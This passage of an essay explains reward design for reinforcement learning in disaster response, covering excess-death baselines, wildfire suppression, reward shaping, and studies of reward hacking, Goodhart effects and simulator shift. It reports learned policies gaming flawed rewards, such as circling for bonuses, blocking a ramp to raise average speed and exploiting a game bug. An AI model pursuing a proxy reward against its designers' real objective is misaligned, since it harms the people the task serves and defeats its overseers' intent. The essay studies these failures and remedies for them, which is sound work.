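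Critics also dispute the baseline used to estimate deaths from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The official toll was still 31 when Stone's *California releases detailed analysis of 2025 LA fires* (2026) reported on the state's review. In a research letter in *JAMA*, Eugenio Paglino and colleagues estimated 440 excess deaths in the county between 5 January and 1 February. Boston University's *Death Count for 2025 LA County Wildfires Likely Higher than Records Show* (2025) explains that 6,371 people died, compared with 5,931 expected. According to HealthDay's *440 deaths in los angeles county reported due to january 2025 wildfires* (2025), the expected number came from a model fitted to data from 2018, 2019 and 2024, which excludes the worst years of the pandemic.

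In *No, The LA Fires Did Not Cause Excess Deaths*, the physician Edward Livingston repeats the analysis for two neighbouring counties, Ventura and San Bernardino, which he describes as upwind of the smoke. He reports the same rise there and concludes that something other than the fires was responsible. The objection is serious because the original design lacks a comparison with unaffected places. It does not show that the fires caused no additional deaths, since the counties differ in other ways and a few dozen deaths would be hard to see in such data. The figure of 440 could also be too low as a final toll, because the count stopped on 1 February. ABC News' *Smoke from LA fires exposed millions of people* (2026) describes a study in which about 7 million residents breathed air with more than 80 times the normal level of lead for a day, and any harm from that would come later.

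### What records do to a reward

Suppose a crew can either free two people from a flooded car or restore power to a dialysis clinic with 60 patients, 5% of whom would otherwise die within six weeks. Freeing the people in the car would save two lives, and restoring power would save three. If the simulator takes its death rates from deaths officially attributed to disasters, the reward for restoring power may be zero, because past death certificates listed kidney failure as the cause. A policy trained on such a reward will favour people in danger of drowning or burning over people who depend on electricity, medicine or clean air. If the designer estimates a separate death rate for each district, the policy will also favour districts where doctors certify disaster deaths carefully.

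Excess deaths avoid that bias but make a poor training signal. Nobody can say which of the 6,371 people who died in Los Angeles would have lived without the fires, let alone which dispatch decision would have saved them. Suppose the estimate of 440 excess deaths is correct and a better response would have prevented a tenth of them, or 44. Chance alone moves a total of 6,371 by about 80 in either direction. Distinguishing the two responses by total deaths would take roughly 26 such fires under each.

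A more workable approach is to use excess-death studies to estimate the risks of things a simulator can track, such as the hours a dialysis patient goes without treatment or an oxygen user goes without power. The reward can then include a penalty for those hours as they happen, which shortens the delay between decision and reward. It still omits any cause of death that nobody has studied.

### Putting out every fire

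In wildfire management, the late outcome of fighting one fire is the next fire. Mild fires are much easier to stop than fires in hot, dry and windy weather. Suppose a region has 90 mild fires in a year, which would each burn 100 hectares if left alone, and 10 extreme ones, which would each burn 1,000. If crews try to stop every fire, they stop 95% of the mild ones and 20% of the extreme ones.

| Policy | Hectares in mild fires | Hectares in extreme fires | Total | Share burnt in extreme fires |
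|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let all fires burn | 9,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 | 53% |
| Suppress all fires | 450 | 8,000 | 8,450 | 95% |

Suppression more than halves the burnt area, but nearly all of what burns now burns severely. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire Suppression Makes Wildfires More Severe...*, call this selection for severe fire the "suppression bias". It can occur without any change in the forest or the climate. In their simulations, it had a larger effect over a human lifetime than fuel accumulation or climate change alone.

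Putting out fires also lets fuel build up. The 8,550 hectares that crews saved from mild fires keep their dead wood and undergrowth, so a later fire there burns hotter and is harder to stop. In *Allowing a Wildfire to Burn*, Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues (2013) simulated a century of later lightning strikes and weather in central Oregon to estimate how much letting one fire burn today would save on fighting future fires by clearing fuel. They concluded that the savings could be substantial, but did not estimate the full balance, which would also include effects on timber, homes and air quality.

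Whether a learned policy accounts for delayed effects depends on the reward's horizon and discounting. Suppose that letting a mild fire burn does $1 million of damage now and reduces expected losses by $200,000 in each of the next 15 years. A reward that covers one season counts only the damage, so the best policy puts the fire out. If the reward covers all 15 years without discounting, the savings total $3 million and the best policy lets the fire burn. With a yearly discount factor γ of 0.9, the savings are worth $1.43 million, which still favours burning. With a γ of 0.8, they are worth only $0.77 million, so the best policy puts the fire out.

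The Deschutes study's 100-year episodes are long enough to capture this trade-off, but simulators of a single fire can't. A reward that counts only new burning, such as Moghaddasi's, makes stopping every fire look ideal. That may be right for a fire heading towards a town, but such a reward is a bad guide for a policy that decides each summer which remote fires to fight.

### Sea walls over decades

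A long horizon is easier to handle when it contains few decisions. An agent that acts every hour makes about 877,000 decisions in a century, while a city that reviews its flood defences once a decade makes only ten. The city's difficulty is uncertainty about the sea level. Suppose a high wall costs $2 billion today, while a low one costs $1 billion and raising it later costs another $1.5 billion. If there is a 40% chance that the sea rises fast enough to need the higher wall, building the low wall first costs $1.6 billion on average, provided that the city monitors the sea and raises the wall in time.

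Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Strategies for Climate Change Adaptation*, trained a policy to make such choices for Manhattan, using observations of sea-level rise as they came in. For sea walls alone, the expected net cost was 6% to 36% lower than with conventional planning methods under moderate greenhouse gas emissions, and 9% to 77% lower under high emissions. When the policy could also adapt buildings or move people away from the shore, costs fell by a further 5% under moderate emissions and 15% under high emissions. The policy also did better than conventional methods in rare, very expensive outcomes, and lost less when the initial beliefs about the climate were wrong.

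These results come from simulation, because training on real outcomes would mean waiting until 2100. They also measure costs in money, which gives more weight to expensive property. Still, the case for learning is stronger here than at the Lido, where one sandbagging rule was enough, because the right height for a wall depends on how the sea level has changed since the last decision.

### When rewards hardly ever come

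Even within a single hour, a reward can come too late for training. A robot searching a collapsed building receives no reward until it finds somebody, and an untrained robot, moving at random, may never do so. If every episode returns zero, the program has nothing to learn from. *AdverSAR* (2022) describes search and rescue as a *sparse-reward* problem because there are few missing people in a large area.

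Designers therefore add intermediate rewards (*reward shaping*). *AdverSAR* gives robots a bonus for visiting places that are new to them or to their teammates. If the bonus were one divided by the number of visits to a place, visiting 100 new places would add 100 to the reward, while visiting one place 100 times would add only 5.2. In *Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2025), a drone starts with a map of the probability that the lost person is in each area. Its reward for seeing an area is that probability, and seeing the area again adds nothing.

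A badly chosen bonus can reward a robot more for continuing to search than for finding a casualty. Suppose that finding the casualty earns 10 and ends the episode, and that the designer adds 0.2 for every step on which the robot keeps moving. At γ = 0.99, moving forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, so the best policy is to avoid the casualty and keep moving indefinitely. Any bonus above 0.1 a step has this effect. At γ = 0.999 the threshold drops to 0.01, so this mistake is easier to make with a longer horizon.

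Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The robot gains nothing by walking in a circle, because it loses on the way out what it gained on the way in. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024)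 lists the removal of such reward cycles as a main advantage of the method.

The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't cover how quickly training finds it. For learners that store action values, shaping with a potential is equivalent to using Φ as the first guess at those values, and a poor guess takes time to correct. If a wall stands between the robot and the casualty, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards the robot for walking up to the wall. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) tested this with PPO on a simulated course of lava and safe paths. A potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit.

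### A coverage potential at work

Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), in *PA-SaR*, used this kind of shaping for a simulated robot that explores rooms and corridors while a fire spreads. On the smallest map, 20 by 20 cells, six casualties wait to be found. The final reward has these parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Detecting a casualty for the first time | +10 |
| Detecting all of them | +50 |
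| End of the episode | +50 × share of the map covered |
| Each step | −0.005 |
| Hitting a wall | −0.1 |
| Hitting a casualty | −1 |
| Coverage potential | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = −30 × share not yet covered, and zero at the end |

Two earlier versions of the reward had failed. The first penalised the robot for being near fire or on dangerous ground, and the robot stayed inactive. The second rewarded the first visit to each cell and gave the same penalty for running out of time whether the robot had searched nearly everything or hardly anything.

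At γ = 0.999, a robot that starts from 40% coverage receives exactly 18 points of discounted shaping reward whatever it does, so standing still gives it no overall advantage. A step that raises coverage from 40% to 42% earns 0.62 from the potential. A step that discovers nothing at 40% still earns 0.018, more than three times the step penalty, but this is part of the same 18-point total. Exploring only makes the robot receive the points earlier, instead of a little at each idle step and the rest at the end.

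The first use of coverage helps the robot learn the task, but coverage also appears in the end-of-episode term, where it changes which policy is best. Ignoring discounting, covering another 20% of the map is worth as much there as finding one more person, so this term partly replaces the task with a proxy.

Neither solved the exploration problem. In tests with one training run each, the robot found all six casualties in 14% of episodes at γ = 0.99, 17% at 0.997 and 16% at 0.999. These results barely differed, although the bonus for completing the search at step 500 is worth 0.33 at the start of the episode when γ = 0.99 and 30 when γ = 0.999. Memory seems to have helped more. On 50 new maps, a network that could retain earlier observations completed 50% of searches, compared with 12% for one that received only the last four observations.

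On a larger test of 250 maps, the policy with memory completed 43% and a conventional planner completed 94%. The planner compares all sequences of four moves and adds a term for the distance to the nearest unexplored area, so a short horizon with a good estimate of what lies beyond it beat a policy trained on whole episodes. The learned policy chose its moves in 12 milliseconds, against 274 for the planner, but it collided about 118 times per episode, against 0.2 for the planner. If all of the policy's collisions were with walls, the penalties would add up to about 12 points, little more than the reward for finding one casualty. A safety check that replaced unsafe moves eliminated the recorded collisions with walls and casualties, but completion fell to 30%.

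Robots that search faster do not always rescue more people. In another of the group's experiments, which used planners instead of learned policies, a central coordinator helped four robots explore faster, but they rescued an average of 2.21 of ten casualties, compared with 2.83 without the coordinator. Only one of the robots could lead people out, so faster exploration did little for those already waiting.

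In the last experiment, four robots had 300 steps to guide ten people out of a burning building. Robots that adjusted to each person's movements rescued 3.08 people on average, and robots that always walked ahead rescued 2.34. About two people died in each case, and roughly five were still inside when time ran out. The better guidance would have saved almost no extra lives if everyone still inside later escaped, and 0.74 extra lives per fire if they all died.

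## What optimisation does to a flawed reward

When a robot keeps moving to collect bonuses, the fault in its reward is obvious as soon as somebody watches the robot. Other faults stay hidden much longer because the reward matches the true objective in every situation the designer has seen.

Suppose a town has up to ten emergency crews on duty each day, and each crew can either clear roads or search houses. A crew's day of searching is worth 2 points to the town and a day of road clearing is worth 1. The designer swaps these values, so the proxy reward is 2 for roads and 1 for searching. Because the town's coordinator has always split the crews evenly, the proxy and the true value would match perfectly across ten years of records. Both are 6 with four crews on duty and 15 with ten.

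A policy trained on this proxy ends up sending every crew to the roads. The table shows how its assignments change during training for a day with ten crews, assuming that training starts with all the crews idle and always makes the change that raises the reward fastest.

| Stage | Crews on roads | Crews searching | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through training | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
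| No crews left idle | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| End of training | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Coordinator's even split | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

While some crews are idle, sending them anywhere does some good, so the true value rises with the reward. Once all ten are busy, the only way to raise the reward further is to move crews from searching to roads, which lowers the true value.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically how the same thing can happen in other MDPs. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so every possible policy is a point in a many-sided solid. A reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly the same direction, moving along the proxy at first improves both. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the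 face, and the new direction may lead away from the true objective. Longer training reaches more faces and so has to turn more often.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" is named after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In its experiments on small artificial tasks with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell as training optimised the proxy in 19.3% of cases, so a flawed proxy often does no such damage. The drops were milder for short-sighted policies, but a disaster-response policy needs a long horizon to take late deaths into account.

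### A definition that needs a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this pattern into a formal definition. They start from a *base policy*, such as existing practice or an imitation of it, and consider only the states and actions that it produces. A reward R̃ is a proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation there:

r = average of [(R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ̃] × [(R − mean of R)/σ] > 0

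where σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π trained on R̃ has a lower true return J than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

The correlation condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The baseline separates hacking from merely mediocre results. In the crew example, the correlation r is 1, the highest possible value, yet the trained policy still scores five points below the coordinator.

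Whether a result counts as hacking depends on the baseline. The all-roads policy would be an improvement on a coordinator who left half the crews idle and split the rest evenly, for a true value of 7.5. A result also counts as hacking only if the reward went up. In the Arctic evacuation, the learned policy saved fewer people than green-first loading, but it also collected less reward, so the fault lay in the training. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude such cases by calling a proxy hackable only if a policy that is optimal for it falls below the baseline in true value.

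### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three kinds.

A reward can include the right quantities but give them the wrong weights. A wildfire reward might count burnt houses and injured firefighters, but give an injury a tenth of the weight that the fire chief would. The policy would then send crews up slopes where the chief would refuse to send them.

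A reward with the wrong concept measures something that only seems equivalent to the goal. Pan's group simulated cars joining a busy road from a ramp and rewarded high average speed instead of short journey times. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the main road, which were far more numerous, could keep their speed. In a wildfire evacuation with 90 cars on the main road and 10 on the ramp, merging might slow everyone to 50 kilometres an hour. Blocking the ramp might let the 90 drive at 60, which would raise the average to 54 but leave the ten households on the ramp in the path of the fire.

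A reward with the wrong scope measures the right quantity in only part of the affected area or period. If a county's flood reward includes only homes inside the county, opening a sluice that floods the neighbouring county counts as a success. The 24-hour episodes on the Lido limit the period the reward measures.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained networks of increasing size on each reward.

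| Fault | Rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 |

Five of the nine rewards therefore led to worse results. The researchers chose the faults by hand, so this count is weak evidence of how often real designers would run into trouble. It also covers only the effect of using larger networks. One Atari reward with the wrong weights did no harm as networks grew, but true reward fell when training went on for longer.

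In four of the five cases the drop was sudden. Behaviour changed at a certain network size, as it did on the ramp, and there was little sign of the change in the results from smaller networks. A service that tested a small policy and then bought a larger one trained on the same reward could not rely on the earlier test.

A policy can also exploit a mistake in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from AI researchers of surprising behaviour, and distinguishes flawed rewards from simulators with bugs or missing rules. Some of Pan's Atari policies exploited a bug that stopped the aircraft at the start of the level, where it earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. Correcting the reward would not help if, say, a flood simulator let boats run without fuel.

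### The pandemic experiment

The pandemic task is the closest of the four to disaster response. Pan and colleagues used an existing simulator of COVID-19 in which people pass from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered. Its population and infection rates come from data on Austin, Texas. Every day the policy receives test results, though not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, which runs from stage 0 to stage 4. They trained the policy with PPO.

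Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print the full reward, which in slightly rearranged form is

reward = −10C − 0.1 × (s/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in s| − 10P

C is the share of the population in critical condition and s is the stage of restrictions. P is the political penalty for tightening restrictions when few people are ill. It equals ((0.005 − ρ)/0.005)² on days when the stage goes up and the share ρ of people infected, critical or dead is below 0.5%, and is zero otherwise.

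Pan's group tested two faulty versions of the reward. Giving the health term too little weight did no harm, possibly because an outbreak also leads to long restrictions, so a policy trained with little weight on illness still gains by preventing one. Leaving out the political cost caused a sharp drop in the true reward once the network was large enough.

Across the tasks, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The pandemic network that the researchers later used as a trusted reference had only two layers of 16 units. They judged six of 13 pandemic policies to be problematic. More random testing of the population also slightly lowered the true reward, perhaps because better information let the policy tighten restrictions sooner.

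Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with two layers of 128 units. Their base policy, which imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used during the pandemic, had a true return of −12.26. Training on the full reward raised the true return to −2.65, but training without the political cost lowered it to −29.57, which is clearly reward hacking by their definition.

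### Whose objective is the true one?

The larger policies in Pan's experiment introduced restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. A public health officer might well call this the best policy in the experiment. It counts as misaligned only because the true reward includes a penalty for the political backlash from acting before the public can see a reason.

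Raising restrictions by one stage when nobody is infected lowers the reward by 10 points, as much as 100 days at the strictest stage or 100 days with 1% of the population in critical condition. At an infection level of 0.25%, the same step lowers it by 2.5 points, as much as 25 such days. If the published returns are simple totals, two early increases in restrictions would be enough to explain the whole 17.3-point gap between the hacked policy and the baseline.

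There is a good argument for including some political cost in the reward. Pan and colleagues point out that restrictions without clear signs of infection may cause unrest, and people who see no reason for a rule may stop following it. But the political cost term is itself a proxy for lost trust and cooperation. A simulator in which people became less willing to comply could measure that loss directly, through the infections it caused.

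In the insulin task, whether a policy counts as misaligned depends on which objective is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the true objective and the patient's health risk as the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, so they counted as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. A policy that keeps a patient healthier at greater expense could therefore count as misaligned in the first study but not in the second. The blocked ramp is a clearer failure, because no planner wants a road on which some drivers never arrive.

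These experiments are therefore good evidence that leaving a term out of a reward can cause a large and sudden loss on that term, but they cannot show that the missing term's weight was justified.

### Rewarding calm after a hurricane

The dispute in the pandemic study is over a term missing from the proxy, but in a recent hurricane study a questionable term is at the centre of the reward. *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Hakke, Boker and colleagues, 2026) trains three simulated agencies to reduce public fear. The model tracks ten indicators between 0 and 1, including fear, physical health, working power supply, available emergency medical services and false news. Each agency learns how much effort to make to keep its own cost function low.

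| Agency | Cost at each step, plus the square of its own effort |
|---|---|
| Communications | fear² + 0.5 × false news² |
| Power | 0.5 × fear² + (power shortfall)² |
| Medical | 0.5 × fear² + 0.5 × (health shortfall)² + (medical service shortfall)² |

The researchers fitted the model to data from Hurricane Harvey and used the same parameters for Hurricane Irma. Fear was about 70% lower for Harvey and 50% lower for Irma than in a simulation where the agencies did nothing.

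| Average over the simulation | Harvey, no action | Harvey, learned | Irma, no action | Irma, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.523 | 0.158 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| Power shortfall | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.014 |
| Health shortfall | 0.410 | 0.371 | 0.647 | 0.616 |
| Medical service shortfall | 0.438 | 0.496 | 0.602 | 0.790 |

The size of the fall in fear depends heavily on the model's assumption that a full unit of messaging directly lowers fear by 0.5 per step, a value the researchers chose to give plausible results. Halving this value cut the reduction for Harvey from 70% to 46%, and doubling it raised the reduction to 81%. A simple rule that sets each agency's effort in proportion to the problem it faces reduced fear by 86%. It had a lower total cost than the learned policies (9.06 against 13.81), although it used more effort and restored less power. Hakke and colleagues object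 that the rule needs central tuning, which agencies with different priorities might not accept.

The worsening medical services are more likely to result from the controller updating its picture of outside conditions only every six steps than from reward hacking, in which it would sacrifice ambulances for calm. Hakke and colleagues describe a trade-off, but in the model's equation the medical agency's effort can only add to the available service. With updates every three steps, the medical shortfall for Harvey was 0.397, lower than with no action, and with updates every twelve steps it was 0.764. The power results depend on the same setting, with shortfalls of 0.108 and 0.023 respectively.

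The reward itself is more worrying, because it can rank a calm city with no power above a frightened city with full power. When the three agencies' costs are added up, fear² has a weight of 2 and the squared power shortfall has a weight of 1. If all else is equal, a city with full power and a fear level of 0.8 has a cost of 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, while a city with no power and a fear level of 0.1 has a lower cost of 2 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.02.

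The incentive is stronger if messaging is also cheaper than repairing power lines. A coordinator with one budget and this combined reward would then pay for a reassurance campaign before sending out repair crews. Messages in the model have no content, so the communications agency would earn the same reward for "The water is safe to drink" whether or not it was true. Hakke and colleagues argue that fear makes people less likely to follow evacuation orders, but a family with no fear of a rising river has little reason to leave. The model includes neither evacuations nor deaths, so the reward would not reflect the harm if they stay.

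This argument is based on the equations, and the study did not observe such behaviour. In its simulations the power supply improved, and the power agency has its own reason to restore it. The fault would be that the reward measures the wrong concept, using fear as a proxy for danger and hardship. A safer design would reward the repair of services directly, limit messages to verified facts, and record fear without optimising it.

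### Staying close to ordinary practice

All the failures described here happened in simulators. The closest examples from real emergencies involve people, such as the ambulance managers who "corrected" their response times. The remedies also come from simulation or theory, and several use a policy that people already trust.

Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare such a policy's actions with those of a new policy in the same situations and flag large differences. On the pandemic policies, three detectors scored 45%, 60% and 88%, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The best of these scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks, so a service would not know in advance which detector to rely on.

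Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the trusted policy during training. They subtract a penalty from the proxy return that grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy:

proxy return − λ√χ²

Here χ² measures the difference between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. If the main road out of town is closed in 1% of hours under existing practice and in 10% under the new policy, χ² is 0.09²/0.01 + 0.09²/0.99 = 0.82. If the new policy closed the road in 2% of hours instead, χ² would be 0.01.

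The method guarantees that the true return will not fall below that of the base policy if the proxy return rises by more than √((1 − r²)χ²) standard deviations. With a correlation r of 0.8, the required rise is 0.54 standard deviations for the policy that closes the road in 10% of hours and 0.06 for the more cautious policy.

The more common approach, widely used to train chatbots, penalises differences in the probability of each action. This penalty can miss gradual drift. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy but led to very different blood sugar levels. Similarly, a reservoir operator who released slightly less water every hour could fill the reservoir before a storm.

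The pandemic results show the difference. The figures are medians over five training runs, and each range covers two ways of measuring the distance between policies.

| Training | True return |
|---|---|
| On the full reward, including political cost | −2.65 |
| On the proxy, staying close in states visited | −10.24 to −10.68 |
| On the proxy, staying close in states and actions | −11.17 to −11.73 |
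| On the proxy, staying close in action probabilities | −12.20 to −12.29 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −12.26 |
| On the proxy alone | −29.57 |

Keeping the new policy close to the base policy in the states it visited prevented the hacking and improved on the base policy, but achieved at most about a fifth of the possible improvement. These figures also depend on choosing the best penalty strength λ by the true reward, which a real service could not measure. With χ² applied to states, the choice of λ hardly mattered over a twentyfold range. With the other distance measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, halving λ from 0.012 to 0.006 worsened the result from −10.60 to −58.08, far worse than with no penalty.

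The method also preserves the faults of the base policy, and its guarantee does not cover actions that the base policy never takes. If crews have never gone to an outlying village, a policy trained this way cannot learn to send them there, however much the reward favours it. In the crew example, the same restriction would have prevented the failure, because the coordinator never sent all ten crews to the roads. For rare disasters, there may be too few records to establish what ordinary practice is.

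### Stopping early

If the true reward rises and then falls during training, a designer could try to stop near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues calculate the stopping point using the angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward. At 0°, the two rank all policies identically. Training stops when the increase in proxy reward per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times the proxy reward's length as a vector.

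In the crew example, the proxy is the arrow (2, 1) and the true reward is the arrow (1, 2), which are 37° apart. The proxy's length is 2.24, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. While some crews are idle, each unit of change raises the proxy by 2.24. Once all are busy, each unit raises it by only 0.71, which is below the threshold, so training stops. The true value is then 13.3 instead of 10, but still below the coordinator's 15. Early stopping prevents a later fall in true value, but it does not guarantee a better result than existing practice.

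The designer has to supply θ without knowing the true reward. A designer who believed the angle was at most 15° would set the threshold at 0.58 and train all the way to 10. Too much caution can also lead to a worse result. If road clearing were really worth 3 and searching 1, stopping at the same point would give 23.3, whereas further training would give 30.

In the experiments, where the researchers knew the angle, early stopping prevented every fall in true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential. Disaster response seems to qualify, but the method needs an estimate of how often the policy reaches every state. In a large simulator, that estimate is noisy and takes a lot of computation.

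### Testing a reward on pairs of outcomes

Asking whether it is better to send all ten crews to the roads or all ten to search houses would have exposed the mistake in the crew example before any training. The town would prefer searching, but sending the crews to the roads would earn a higher reward. The records could not show this conflict because neither had ever happened. Imagined outcomes can cover situations outside ordinary practice, which is where flawed rewards cause harm. Comparing the calm blackout with the frightened city is the same kind of check.

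Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such comparisons to build a reward from scratch, without running the simulator. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the level of restrictions. The program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, collects judgements of which is better, and finds weights that fit those judgements. It chooses pairs that the remaining candidate rewards rank differently, so that each judgement is informative.

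The researchers tested the method on Pan's pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks. They measured how well the new reward ranked 500 simulated histories, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the true reward, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For the pandemic, after 2,000 comparisons with answers generated from the true reward, the score was 0.94 without political cost and 0.73 with it. If ties are ignored, the two rewards agreed on about 97% and 87% of pairs, respectively. When a language model answered the questions from a detailed written description, the score was 0.71 without political cost and 0.32 with it. Political cost, the term that caused the trouble in Pan's experiment, was also the hardest to recover, even from a description more detailed than most officials would write.

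No person judged any of the pairs, so it is unknown whether emergency managers could answer hundreds of such questions consistently, especially when some of the imagined outcomes are physically impossible. The researchers also trained no policies on the finished rewards. The 500 histories came from policies trained on the true reward, so they may not include the strange behaviour that a flawed reward would encourage. The all-roads day would probably be missing from such a set, just as it was from the town's records. A service would therefore have to repeat the comparisons after training, using what the new policy does in the simulator.

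## When the real disaster differs from the simulator

A policy can learn from a sound reward and still fail because its simulator was wrong. Suppose the designer of the boat example forgets the debris, so the channel into Harbour never closes during training. In that simulator, sending both boats to Eastside first always scores slightly better than sending one to Harbour (14.3 against 14.2), and a fully trained policy will do it every time. On the real river, the same opening scores only 12.95 on average, because it often leaves three people cut off in Harbour. Longer training in the same simulator would make the policy more likely to choose the worse opening.

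*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to five possible sources: the starting situation, what the policy observes, how its chosen actions turn into real ones, how the world responds, and the reward. Methods that coped well with a change in one of these often did badly with a change in another, so calling a policy "robust" means little without specifying which change it is robust to.

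Continuing to train the policy during the real disaster could make things worse. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a "downward spiral" that starts when value estimates learned in a simulator are wrong in the real world. Each update then favours actions whose value the program overestimates, and those actions lead to unfamiliar states where the estimates are even less reliable.

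### Fire, weather, roads, people and sensors

Everything else in the simulator reacts to the hazard model. For wildfires, Cardil compared the predicted and observed speed of 1,853 fires over their first hours in *Performance of operational fire spread models in California*. The average error was 47%, with 26% in shrubs and about 67% in timber, where the models mostly underestimated speed. The models ran automatically, and an analyst who adjusted the inputs during a fire might do better. An older survey by Cruz and Alexander (2013), *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates*, found that models tended to underestimate speed in three quarters of 49 datasets.

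If a simulator underestimates how fast a fire spreads, a policy trained in it learns to act as if it has more time than it does. Timber fires in Cardil's data advanced at 0.66 kilometres an hour on average. If a simulator moves such a fire a third more slowly, at 0.44 kilometres an hour, the fire takes about four and a half hours to reach a town two kilometres away, while the real fire takes three. A crew that needs four hours to cut a firebreak would finish in time in every training episode but would need another hour when the real fire arrived.

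Fitting the fire model to data reduces its errors but does not eliminate them. *Neural-Parameterized Cellular Automata for Wildfire Spread* (2026) tested a learned model on six real fires and measured overlap, the area burnt in both the prediction and reality divided by the area burnt in either. The best result was 0.74. If the predicted and real fires were the same size, about 15% of each would lie outside the other, and that area could easily include a village.

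Forecasts are a second source of error. Cardil found that fuel maps contributed most to the bias in predicted speed, followed by wind. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) used 144 variables, including weather, terrain, satellite data and the fire's recent growth, to predict how much American wildfires would grow by the next day. Its best model explained about 30% of the variation. The average error was 367 acres, more than the median daily growth of 258 acres in the data.

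Road failures are hard to simulate because they affect many vehicles at once. Suppose each of ten buses has a 5% chance of arriving too late. If the delays are independent, there is practically no chance that all ten are late. If all ten depend on one bridge that has a 5% chance of closing, the average number of late buses is still 0.5, but the chance that all ten are late is 5%. This outcome practically never occurs in a simulator that adds a separate random delay to each journey, so training does not reward the policy for keeping some buses on the other side of the river.

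Orders and warnings can fail too. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) examined the January 2025 Los Angeles fires for the county and found "communications vulnerabilities" and outdated policies. Carrier Management (2025) reports that these policies and a lack of resources delayed evacuation warnings.

Even when a warning arrives, many people stay. Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, estimated how many people had left the evacuation zones by comparing the number of Facebook users in each area with the usual number. The estimated share who had left peaked at about 60% in the Palisades fire and 40% in the Eaton fire. West Altadena received its first evacuation order at 3:25 a.m., more than nine hours after the Eaton fire started, and 15 of that fire's 17 deaths occurred there.

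The percentages are rough because the data covers only people who share their location with Facebook, in squares 2.4 kilometres wide and blocks of eight hours, with random noise added for privacy. A phone that lost power or signal might also look like a departure. Still, a simulator in which everyone leaves when told to would be far from either estimate. Such a simulator would also make a late order look almost as good as an early one, as long as the roads stayed clear.

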